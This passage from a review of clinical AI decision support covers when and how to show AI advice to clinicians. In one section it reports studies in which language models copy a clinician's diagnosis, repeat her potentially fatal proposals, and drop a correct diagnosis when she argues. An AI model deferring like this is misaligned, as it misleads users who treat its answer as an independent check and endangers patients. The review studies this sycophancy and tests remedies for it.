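After seeing the advice, physicians in the clinician-first group improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded what they would have decided alone. They finished slightly faster, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 688. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the clinician-first instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds.

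Both orders worked much better than the ordinary chatbot had in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their software, which supports the suspicion that poor prompting contributed to Goh's weaker results. But their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% of Goh's.

### Answering first while the AI fails

The strongest argument for having clinicians judge a case before they see AI advice is that it should protect patients when the tool malfunctions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as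 normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and 0% on the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen picture of the heartbeat also came from different recordings, which should have been a further clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer just before each recording. The others classified the recording and rated their confidence first, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again before deciding.

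Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first gave no overall protection. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%.

Each block had ten recordings, so the gap in the last block is little more than one recording per person. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points, so answering first may have done no harm. But if answering first strongly protected people against a failing AI, this experiment should have shown at least some sign of it.

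The participants' confidence suggests why answering first didn't help. In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy stayed roughly the same from block to block, but confidence in those answers fell. As the AI got worse, it contradicted these participants more often, and they could conclude either that the AI was failing or that they were. They had just heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so many seem to have doubted themselves. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

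A first answer can therefore protect a clinician only if she trusts it enough to defend it. Nearly half of these participants had no professional experience, and as a group they rated their skill at listening to hearts as average. A cardiologist might have kept her first answer more often. She would also have had the patient in front of her and could have checked the pulse and blood pressure.

### Support for concurrent display

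The analysis of 52 clinical studies that HIFA summarises found that clinicians gained more when they reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgment first. Less experienced clinicians also gained more than senior ones. This evidence is broader than any single experiment can provide, and it contradicts the usual advice to answer first. However, the studies that showed the case and the AI's output together may also have had better tools or more junior participants, which could explain the larger gains. An experiment that assigns similar clinicians to each order avoids this problem.

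*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests both procedures with PULSE, a system that combines a language model trained on medical text with a search of published research. Its developers tried it on 82 difficult case reports of hormonal and metabolic diseases, many of them very rare. In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had the output from the start.

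PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for unaided junior specialists and 23% for unaided residents. With its help, accuracy was similar in serial and concurrent use. The five specialists who used it serially reached 48% to 56%, and the three who used it concurrently reached 45% to 60%. The residents did at least as well, at 49% to 62%.

The physicians who diagnosed alone first ended up agreeing with PULSE more closely than those who saw its output from the start. For each physician, Huang and colleagues calculated a correlation between getting a case right and PULSE getting it right, where 1 means both were right and wrong on exactly the same cases. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 for physicians who diagnosed alone first and from 0.29 to 0.75 for those who saw the output from the start. In the dog X-ray study, by contrast, agreement was closer when the advice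 appeared early.

This comparison is weak, because different people used each procedure and three of the six in the concurrent group were residents. But it shows that answering first doesn't always make clinicians independent of the advice. When these specialists looked at a case again, they had PULSE's answer to react to and little reason to redo the analysis. If they had been guessing at a disease they had never seen, following PULSE was sensible.

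### Why the results conflict

Whether an experiment favours early or late advice depends partly on how often its AI is wrong. Advice tends to influence clinicians more when they see it early, which raises both the correction rate and the misled rate. Suppose clinicians who see the advice early correct 70% of the errors they could correct, but the advice misleads them in 50% of the cases where it could. For clinicians who answer first, the corresponding rates are 50% and 20%. The table applies these invented rates to the 1,000 cases from the section on measurement, then to a failing tool that is right much less often.

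| | Tool working normally | Tool failing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 160 | 60 |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | 160 |
| Gain with early advice | +82 | −38 |
| Gain with clinician-first | +68 | −2 |

Here, an experiment on ordinary cases would favour early advice, and one with many planted errors would favour having the clinician judge first, even though clinicians behave the same way in both. With these rates, early advice is better when cases where only the AI is right outnumber those where only the clinician is right by more than three to two. A good tool may easily meet that condition on average but fail it for one group of patients or after a faulty update.

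The dog X-ray study fits this account, since showing the advice early helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Everett's trial also fits, since the AI was better than the physicians and nobody had planted errors. The heart-sound experiment doesn't fit, because the AI was wrong very often and answering before seeing its advice still didn't help. The AI's error rate alone therefore doesn't fully explain the results.

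Clinicians' confidence in their own first answers may explain some of the rest. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience and were looking for findings they see at work, hardly changed their answers. Huang's junior specialists changed theirs a great deal when faced with diseases that many doctors never encounter. If this explanation is right, clinician-first ordering mainly protects people who are already confident, who are also the most likely to reject good advice.

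The type of answer matters too. An early list of next steps may help a clinician more than it misleads her, because she can add a good suggestion without giving up any of her own ideas. The effect of the order can also depend on what appears with the answer. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred more when the AI's explanations came first.

Experiments also measure different outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that studies define effectiveness inconsistently and mostly use short-term task scores rather than patient outcomes. The choice of measure mattered in Everett's trial, where the orders led to similar total scores but clearly different results on the decisions that would directly affect a patient. None of these experiments measured whether clinicians who always see advice first lose the ability to work without it, although keeping that skill is one of the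 main reasons to ask for an unaided answer.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer first

A language model can anchor on a doctor's diagnosis if she includes it in her prompt, whereas a nodule detector receives only the X-ray. Everett and colleagues noticed signs of this anchoring in their transcripts. Their instructions told the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but in the clinician-first group it received the case and the answers together. They compared 29 of these exchanges with 29 from the AI-first group on the same two cases. The AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first exchanges, but all three of a matched physician's diagnoses in only 3% of the AI-first exchanges. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

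This was a small, unplanned check, and repeating a diagnosis does no harm if the diagnosis is right. But the repetition may help explain why the clinician-first group did less well on next steps, since a second opinion adds less when it repeats what the physician has already written.

An AI that sometimes copies a doctor's diagnosis is less useful as a check on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that her diagnosis is right in 75 of 100 cases. An independent AI gives the same diagnosis in 80% of the cases where she is right and in 10% of those where she is wrong. It then agrees with her in 62.5 cases on average, and she is right in 60 of those, or 96%. Now suppose that the AI copies her diagnosis half of the time and otherwise works independently. It agrees with her more often, in about 81 cases, but she is right in only 83% of them. It also disagrees with only about 11 of her 25 errors,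 compared with 22 or 23 for the independent AI.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of clinician input on 21 versions of eight models, from GPT-4o (released in 2024) to Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025). Each model first analysed published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 61 in total, without this input. It then analysed each case again after being given a simulated clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps and told to do its own analysis. Some models were set to do more step-by-step reasoning before they answered.

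When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, all 21 model versions were more likely to include it in theirs, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain is just copying. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were 5.4 points less likely to include it than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points and that of GPT-5 without additional reasoning by 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. Everett's trial used a model of GPT-4o's generation, so its 48% may overstate the problem for newer models.

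The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. In the misleading version of each case, the clinician proposed some next steps that could harm the patient, and independent clinicians graded the severity of the potential harm. Across 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting. A doctor might mistake such an answer for independent support for a step that only she had suggested.

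Lopez and colleagues reduced the problem with simple changes to the prompt. They stated that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, described her as inexperienced, or did both. For GPT-5, each of these three options recovered the accuracy lost when the clinician was misleading and kept the benefit when she was correct. The changes were less successful with potentially fatal suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41% of these at least once with the original prompt, and between 37% and 52% with the changed prompts.

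Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Across all models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that clinicians had proposed. A hospital would also have to pay for 20 answers per case instead of one.

A model that resists the clinician completely is not ideal either. In another test, the simulated clinician argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one in 97% of runs. The GPT-5 versions with additional reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis in only 6–7% of runs, but corrected a wrong one in only about 27%. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing about whether she is right when a model like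 GPT-4o switches to her diagnosis, and little more when a model like these GPT-5 versions does not.

If a model is suggestible, Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to get its list of diagnoses before entering their own. This keeps the AI's opinion independent, but a doctor who reads the list before forming her own view may anchor on it. If she answers first and then pastes her answer into the chat, it may bias the model's answer. Software can avoid both problems by keeping the two opinions separate until each is complete.

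### Recording both opinions before either sees the other

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a test that a hospital could ask for before buying a diagnostic tool. The physician and the AI get the same case, each records an impression before seeing the other's, and the hospital then looks at what happens when they disagree. The same arrangement could work in daily practice:

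1. The software sends the patient's information to the AI without the clinician's opinion, and stores the AI's answer where she can't see it.
2. The clinician studies the case, then records her answer and how sure she is of it.
3. The software locks both answers and shows them side by side.
4. She can now question a language model about its reasoning, since its original answer is already on record.
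5. She keeps or changes her answer, and the software saves her final decision.

In Everett's trial, instructing the model to ignore the physician's answers did not work reliably when those answers were in the same message, so the software has to enforce the separation. The hospital should send the case to the model in one request without any opinion, save the result, and use a second request to compare it with the physician's answers.

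Complete independence is still difficult because patient records contain many opinions. A referral letter may say "suspected pneumonia", and even an order for a particular scan reveals what somebody was worried about. The hospital can withhold the clinician's own assessment from the AI and label earlier doctors' diagnoses as unconfirmed, but it can't remove every hint without removing information that the AI needs. If a doctor and an AI have both read the same referral letter, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the letter may have influenced both.

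No trial has yet compared this design with the simpler procedures. Bentegeac's experiment used a setup similar to this design, in that GPT-5 produced its suggestions without access to the participants' answers, but the participants still left more than half of their correctable errors uncorrected. Keeping the AI independent may improve the advice without making clinicians more willing to take it.

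According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode recommends in a 2026 *JAMA Internal Medicine* review that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI, and he asks developers to design software that lets them do so. The accuracy results so far do not strongly support this. Everett's trial slightly favored the opposite order, and the heart-sound experiment found no protective effect. The better arguments are that an unaided answer makes later agreement meaningful, helps clinicians keep their skills, and lets the hospital measure the correction and misled rates on its own patients.

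A forced first answer can also become a formality, which may be one reason for the weak first answers in Bentegeac's experiment. On a busy ward, a doctor could type the first diagnosis that comes to mind just to unlock the AI's answer. She would miss the benefit of thinking the case through, and the hospital's measurements would overstate the tool's usefulness. Asking for only one diagnosis and a confidence rating would keep the task short enough for doctors to take seriously, and the hospital could check whether first answers get worse over time. If most cases are routine, the hospital could also show the AI's answer only when it contradicts the doctor's.

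This design is a reasonable starting point for decisions that can wait a few minutes and that the clinician is competent to make alone. It is a poor choice when delay could harm the patient, or when the clinician knows so little about the problem that her first answer would be a guess. In those situations, the hospital can show the advice immediately and ask for an unaided first answer only in a small random sample of cases where waiting is safe. The hospital could use this sample to estimate roughly how often the advice corrects or misleads its clinicians.

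## Choosing how much to show: answer, confidence, explanation or critique

After deciding when clinicians see the AI's advice, a hospital has to decide what to show them. The screen could show a single word, a detailed critique of the clinician's plan, or something in between. Extra detail is worth the reading time if it helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong, but some details only make the advice more persuasive.

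In the first 1,000-case example, only the AI was right in 160 cases and only the clinician in 60. With the correction and misled rates both at 50%, the advice gained 50 correct decisions (80 − 30). A display that made all advice more convincing might raise both rates to 60%, for a gain of 60 (96 − 36). A display that made weak advice easier to spot might raise the correction rate to 60% and lower the misled rate to 40%, for a gain of 72 (96 − 24). Average scores rise in both cases, so a hospital that looks only at averages can wrongly conclude that a display helps clinicians judge the advice when it only makes them more likely to follow it.

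### A bare label

A clinician can read a label such as "pneumonia" in a second. She can move on if it matches her own answer and look again if it doesn't. But the label looks equally certain whether the model gave pneumonia a probability of 51% or 99%.

The AI's answer alone may still provide most of the benefit. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several displays in an experiment with visual puzzles. Participants got 24.6% of the puzzles right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answers. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the answer made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. Clinicians might benefit more from an explanation because they can check it against their training. But a hospital should compare any more detailed display with both the answer alone and no AI, or it will credit the explanation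 with gains that came from the answer.

### A probability

A probability lets a clinician decide whether the risk is high enough to act on. If she would order a CT scan for any shadow with more than a 5% chance of being cancer, she needs to know whether the tool's estimate is 1% or 8%, which she can't tell from a tool that would label the shadow "benign" in either case.

A displayed probability is useful only if it is calibrated. To check this, the hospital groups past cases by the probability shown and counts how many patients in each group had the condition. If the tool assigned a probability of about 80% to each of 200 films and only 100 of them show a nodule, the actual chance in that group is 50%. The hospital should then correct the numbers or stop showing them.

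A tool can lose its calibration just by moving to a new hospital. Suppose the first section's nodule detector, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, was developed on films of which half showed a nodule. On those films, 90% of its marks would have been right, so the developers could accurately have attached "90%" to each one. In the first section's hospital, where 2% of films show a nodule, only about 16% of its marks are right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. A doctor who believes the 90% will order far too many scans.

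*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that, in earlier studies, users wanted to know how uncertain the AI was but often struggled to understand the display, and that showing uncertainty had mixed effects on whether they followed the advice. In the puzzle experiment, people recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw probabilities and from 16.2% when they saw written explanations. But those who saw probabilities agreed with fewer of its right answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%).

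*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested an uncertainty display on 30 US pharmacists between January and May 2023. The pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. They did 100 checks with AI and 100 without. With the AI, 15 saw only whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape, while the other 15 also saw a chart of the model's probabilities. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that it would make enough errors to study.

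| Prescription and advice | Right decisions, matches only | Right decisions, matches and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approves it | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities protected pharmacists from advice to approve a wrong drug. The evidence is very thin, because only two of the 100 prescriptions were of this kind. Each group therefore made only 30 such decisions, and the percentages correspond to 25 and 23 right answers. Across all prescriptions, pharmacists who saw only the matches did slightly better than those who saw the probabilities, at 94.2% compared with 93.1%. Those working without AI scored 91.3%.

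The probabilities seem to have made pharmacists doubt good advice too. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions, 15 of them wrongly, and the AI is right about all 1,000. At the trial's rates, adding the probabilities would cause about 50 more needless rejections and catch less than one more wrong drug. A pharmacy might accept that trade-off, since a second check is quick and a wrong drug can be dangerous.

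### The AI's record on similar cases

Clinicians may find it easier to use a record of how often the tool has been right about similar patients. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study with 272 participants, comparing five ways of telling people about an AI's performance. Decisions improved when participants were told how the AI had performed on earlier cases resembling the current one, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Telling them its overall accuracy, which the researchers call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. The abstract does not describe the participants as clinicians, so the result may not carry over to hospitals.

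Overall accuracy may help so little because it averages ordinary cases with unusual ones, where a tool can do much worse. A tool that is right in 95% of 900 ordinary cases and 45% of 100 unusual ones is 90% accurate overall. A doctor with an unusual patient needs to see the 45% figure, because if she sees "90% accurate" she will trust advice that is wrong more often than not.

A record based on few cases is less reliable, though. If the tool was right in 14 of 20 similar cases, the record is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The screen should therefore show the count ("right in 14 of 20 similar cases"). The hospital also has to decide which cases are similar. If software matches patients by age and blood pressure, it may miss a feature that makes the tool unreliable, such as an artificial heart valve.

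Participants in the study by Gurney and colleagues made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. A hospital that judged a display by asking staff whether it helped them understand the tool could therefore reject one that improves their decisions.

### A marked image region

A box or heat map shows the clinician where to look, which helps with small or faint findings. It doesn't show whether the AI has interpreted the region correctly. A heat map over a white patch in the lung looks much the same whether the patch is pneumonia or a collapsed area that the model has mistaken for pneumonia. This may be one reason the image explanations in Jabbour's experiment did so little to protect clinicians from biased predictions.

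*AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster, Mahmood and Huang, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. According to the Radiological Society of North America, "local" explanations highlight the parts of the image that mattered most, and "global" explanations show similar images from previous cases. DOTmed reports that when the AI's advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with local explanations and 26.1% accurate with global ones.

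Highlighting gains 7.5 points when the advice is right and loses 2.5 when it is wrong, so on these figures it is the better choice for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time. But neither display prevented wrong advice from misleading physicians. Paul Yi, who worked on the study, said physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly when it highlighted regions, whether or not it was right.

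Explanations can also increase confidence without improving decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system whose explanations closely matched those experts use. Compared with the same support without explanations, the explanations made clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but no more accurate. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reported better accuracy, so the question is still open for melanoma.

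### A written explanation

A written explanation gives the clinician statements she can check, so she may notice that the AI has misread a blood result or ignored an allergy. But a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o (a 2024 model that was right 73.4% of the time), then divided the points again. They were paid according to the accuracy of these estimates. The researchers randomly assigned students to see either one recommended drug or the AI's top two with probabilities, each with or without an explanation.

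One question described a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack. His LDL cholesterol was slightly above target and his triglycerides, another blood fat, were very high. The AI gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%. According to its explanation, atorvastatin lowers cholesterol and has proven benefits for patients at very high risk of heart disease, while fenofibrate works particularly well against severely raised triglycerides. A student could confirm each of these statements and still not know which problem to treat first.

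Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The AI was usually right, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would lower average accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than 56% of cases, which could happen in one group of patients even with a tool that is accurate overall.

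Adding probabilities did not make students more careful. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that a probability such as 70% would otherwise leave. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

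Explanations did the most harm to the students who knew the most and had appropriate doubts. These students gained 3.6 points from explanations but lost 12.4 when the AI was wrong. If the 3.6 is the gain when the AI was right, they would on average have done slightly better without explanations.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to language models producing equally persuasive explanations for right and wrong answers. This may not be true of every model, because a case that misleads a model may also leave it with weaker arguments. A hospital could check by asking clinicians to rate how persuasive they find explanations for both right and wrong answers, without telling them which are which. If the explanations for wrong answers are rated just as highly, they are not helping clinicians spot errors.

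These participants were students answering exam-style questions, although the paper often calls them physicians. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different amounts of training, in one experiment with 623 laypeople and another with 153 primary care physicians. All of them used an AI to help diagnose skin conditions. The displays were a prediction with the AI's confidence, similar images, a heat map, or an explanation written by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

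The written explanations had the largest effects on laypeople. According to Digital Health Insights, they raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong. If both figures use the same baseline, explanations help laypeople on average only if the AI is right in more than about 61% of cases.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong answer. Medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which fits the results from China. Orson Xu, the lead author, told MIT IMES that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". An expert can check the explanation against what she already knows, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence.

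Despite their resistance, the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before answering, particularly when it came with a written explanation. A hospital that offers written explanations therefore has a reason to show them after the clinician has recorded an answer, although the evidence for answering first is otherwise mixed.

Specialists may gain more from explanations than from answers alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis or a comparison of several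 possible diagnoses. Radiologists can check each step against the image, whereas the students in China had only a few lines of text to check an argument against.

An explanation can also be medically correct without being the reason for the model's answer. If a clinician asks a chatbot why it chose pneumonia, she may get a good textbook argument for pneumonia when a phrase in the referral letter actually caused the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that faithfulness matters particularly in medicine, and compares asking a model to justify its answer with methods that estimate how much each word contributed. A third approach selects parts of the text and then makes the prediction from those parts alone, so the clinician knows which text the model used, though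 not whether it used that text sensibly.

### Retrieved evidence

The software can retrieve material for the clinician to check its answer against, such as a guideline, a passage from the patient's record or images of confirmed cases, instead of giving reasons for the answer.

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), a study outside medicine, people judging an AI's answers to questions agreed with 89% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. When they also saw the background text needed to check the answers, they agreed with far fewer of the wrong answers and just as many of the right ones. A hospital would want the same result, but its software has to find the relevant text, which the experiment supplied, and could return a trial whose participants were much younger than the patient.

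Retrieved examples have done well in some tests with non-experts. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) revisits work by Chen and colleagues in which similar examples were the only type of explanation that improved overall performance. The results for physicians are less clear. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested comparison images on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. If the AI diagnosed a collapsed lung, the software could show four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as collapsed lungs. A physician whose patient's X-ray looked different would have a reason to doubt the AI.

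When the AI was right, physicians chose the correct diagnosis 69% of the time with comparison images, 65% with a heat map, 64% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. Each physician saw only three X-rays with each display, so the differences between the three AI displays could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was between 24% and 27% in all four conditions, so these X-rays were probably hard for everyone. The comparison images did not help physicians catch the AI's errors.

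The choice of examples may be part of the problem. Four images of the AI's chosen diagnosis show what it can look like, but an X-ray that is hard to read may fit more than one diagnosis. Showing two examples of the AI's first choice and two of its second would give the physician a fairer comparison, though Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

### A critique of the clinician's plan

A critique responds to what the clinician has already written. It could point out that the plan includes a drug the patient is allergic to, or that the diagnosis doesn't explain the patient's low sodium.

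A critique can mislead a clinician whose plan is right. A language model asked to find weaknesses will usually find some, and a long list of minor objections can make a good plan look poor. The hospital can limit critiques to specific problems, such as a conflict with the patient's record, a missing test or a dangerous combination of drugs, and let the software report that it found none. The hospital should also test the software on plans that experts consider right, and count how often clinicians abandon them after reading the critique.

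There is little evidence on what a critique achieves by itself. Everett's software commented on the physicians' answers but also listed the AI's own diagnoses, so the trial can't separate their effects.

### Treatment advice that clinicians adapt

A clinician can accept part of a treatment recommendation and change the rest. In a sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested how the format of the advice affects this.

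The researchers first compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had actually done for 6,928 past patients. They estimated that the model did better overall, but that its advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. They then ran the experiment on six complex cases. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for each case, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. Each physician saw one of three formats.

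| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

Physicians did not do significantly better or worse with any of the formats than with no AI. But those who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought less direct advice would make physicians reason for themselves.

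Physicians seem to have used the single recommendation as a starting point to improve on. When it was poor, 38.8% of those who saw it chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluids but a different use of drugs that raise blood pressure, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did.

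However, physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data, so another experiment needs to confirm the result. Because the correction and misled rates don't account for adapted plans, a hospital should score final treatment plans directly.

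When the AI listed several options, physicians moved towards the listed plans whether the list was good or poor, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". When the AI instead listed options to avoid and included a good treatment among them, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

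Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation takes less effort to read and leaves more attention for the patient. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at how each piece of information affects a clinician's thinking. In it, 25 doctors training in intensive care thought aloud while planning treatment for four sepsis patients, with AI displays for three of them. The displays combined eight kinds of "reasoning cue", such as a risk score, an unusual feature of the case, or how often previous clinicians had chosen a treatment.

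Just mentioning a treatment could lead doctors to consider it. For a 71-year-old man who might have had too much fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six doctors without AI. When the display flagged an unusual feature, a woman's history of heart valve disease, four of five doctors looked for other evidence about her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid.

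Seeing what colleagues had done could make doctors doubt their plans. One doctor was about to stop fluids and give a diuretic, but started looking for alternatives when she saw that almost nobody had done this for similar patients. This works like a critique, but it compares her plan with common practice, which may be poor. A display could also reassure doctors, and some who saw no difference in predicted deaths between two treatments took it as permission to follow their usual practice.

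Each display appeared only five or six times per case, and the study did not measure whether the doctors' decisions improved. But it gives a hospital a better way to choose what to show, which is to match the information to the difficulty clinicians have. The software can mention a treatment they tend to overlook, or point out the facts that don't fit when they settle on an explanation too early. The doctors saw little use for AI in decisions that already follow a protocol, such as giving antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis, and more in decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give.

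### When to show more and when to show less

The case for full transparency is that clinicians need to see the AI's mistakes to correct them. If the AI used yesterday's kidney result, for example, only a display of its inputs will reveal this. Clinicians also have to justify their decisions to patients, and some regulations call for explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides some support. It tested an AI that combined several types of data and measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. This rose from 61.8% when people saw only the overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have scored 75% by always following it.

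The case for showing less is that clinicians have limited time, and the results from China suggest that what they read can make them more confident in an error. Khanna and colleagues estimated from students' answers that giving everyone explanations would achieve 52% of the best possible benefit, while explaining only the advice in which the AI was most confident would achieve 70%. A hospital would first have to check that its model is right more often when it is more confident.

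The disagreement is easier to settle if the hospital separates facts about the advice from arguments for it. The age of the data, missing test results and the tool's record on similar patients should be on the screen by default, because they help a clinician judge whether to trust the advice and they take little space. The arguments can be shown when she asks for them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest something similar, with the most direct information first and more available on request. This approach still needs testing, because in Kokje's face-matching experiment people who asked for an additional score tended to reject correct verdicts.

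Longer explanations suit tasks where the clinician has time and can check each step against the patient or the image, such as making a difficult diagnosis as a specialist or choosing between treatments that depend on a patient's other diseases. A short display suits fast, repetitive work such as checking prescriptions, where each needless doubt recurs hundreds of times a week. It also suits people who can't yet judge an explanation on their own, unless a supervisor goes through it with them.

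### One patient, three displays

One case in the sepsis experiment was a 63-year-old woman whom the researchers called Margaret Kim. She had been healthy until a kidney infection led to sepsis. She had received 1 litre of fluid in the emergency department, but her blood pressure was still only 71/53. She was slightly breathless and had faint crackles in her lungs, so more fluid might make her breathing worse. The doctor had to choose more fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) or a combination of the two.

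The table shows what she might see in each of the experiment's three formats. The advice itself is invented.

| Format | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | Give up to 1 litre of fluid and start one vasopressor |
| Options to consider | Give up to 1 litre of fluid and start one vasopressor; give more than 1 litre of fluid without a vasopressor; give no fluid and start one vasopressor |
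| Options to avoid | Give a diuretic without a vasopressor; give neither fluid nor a vasopressor |

All three displays could come from the same estimates. Listing the options to avoid helps little, because few doctors would leave such a low blood pressure untreated. The options to consider include both more fluid and no fluid, and she is trying to decide between those two.

The single recommendation gives her one plan to test against what she can see. She might agree with the fluid but worry about starting a vasopressor too soon, so she gives some fluid first and adds the drug only if the blood pressure doesn't respond. The model could not have recommended this, because its options didn't include plans that depend on the patient's response. In the experiment, physicians who saw the single recommendation for this patient were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan like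 this than those without AI.

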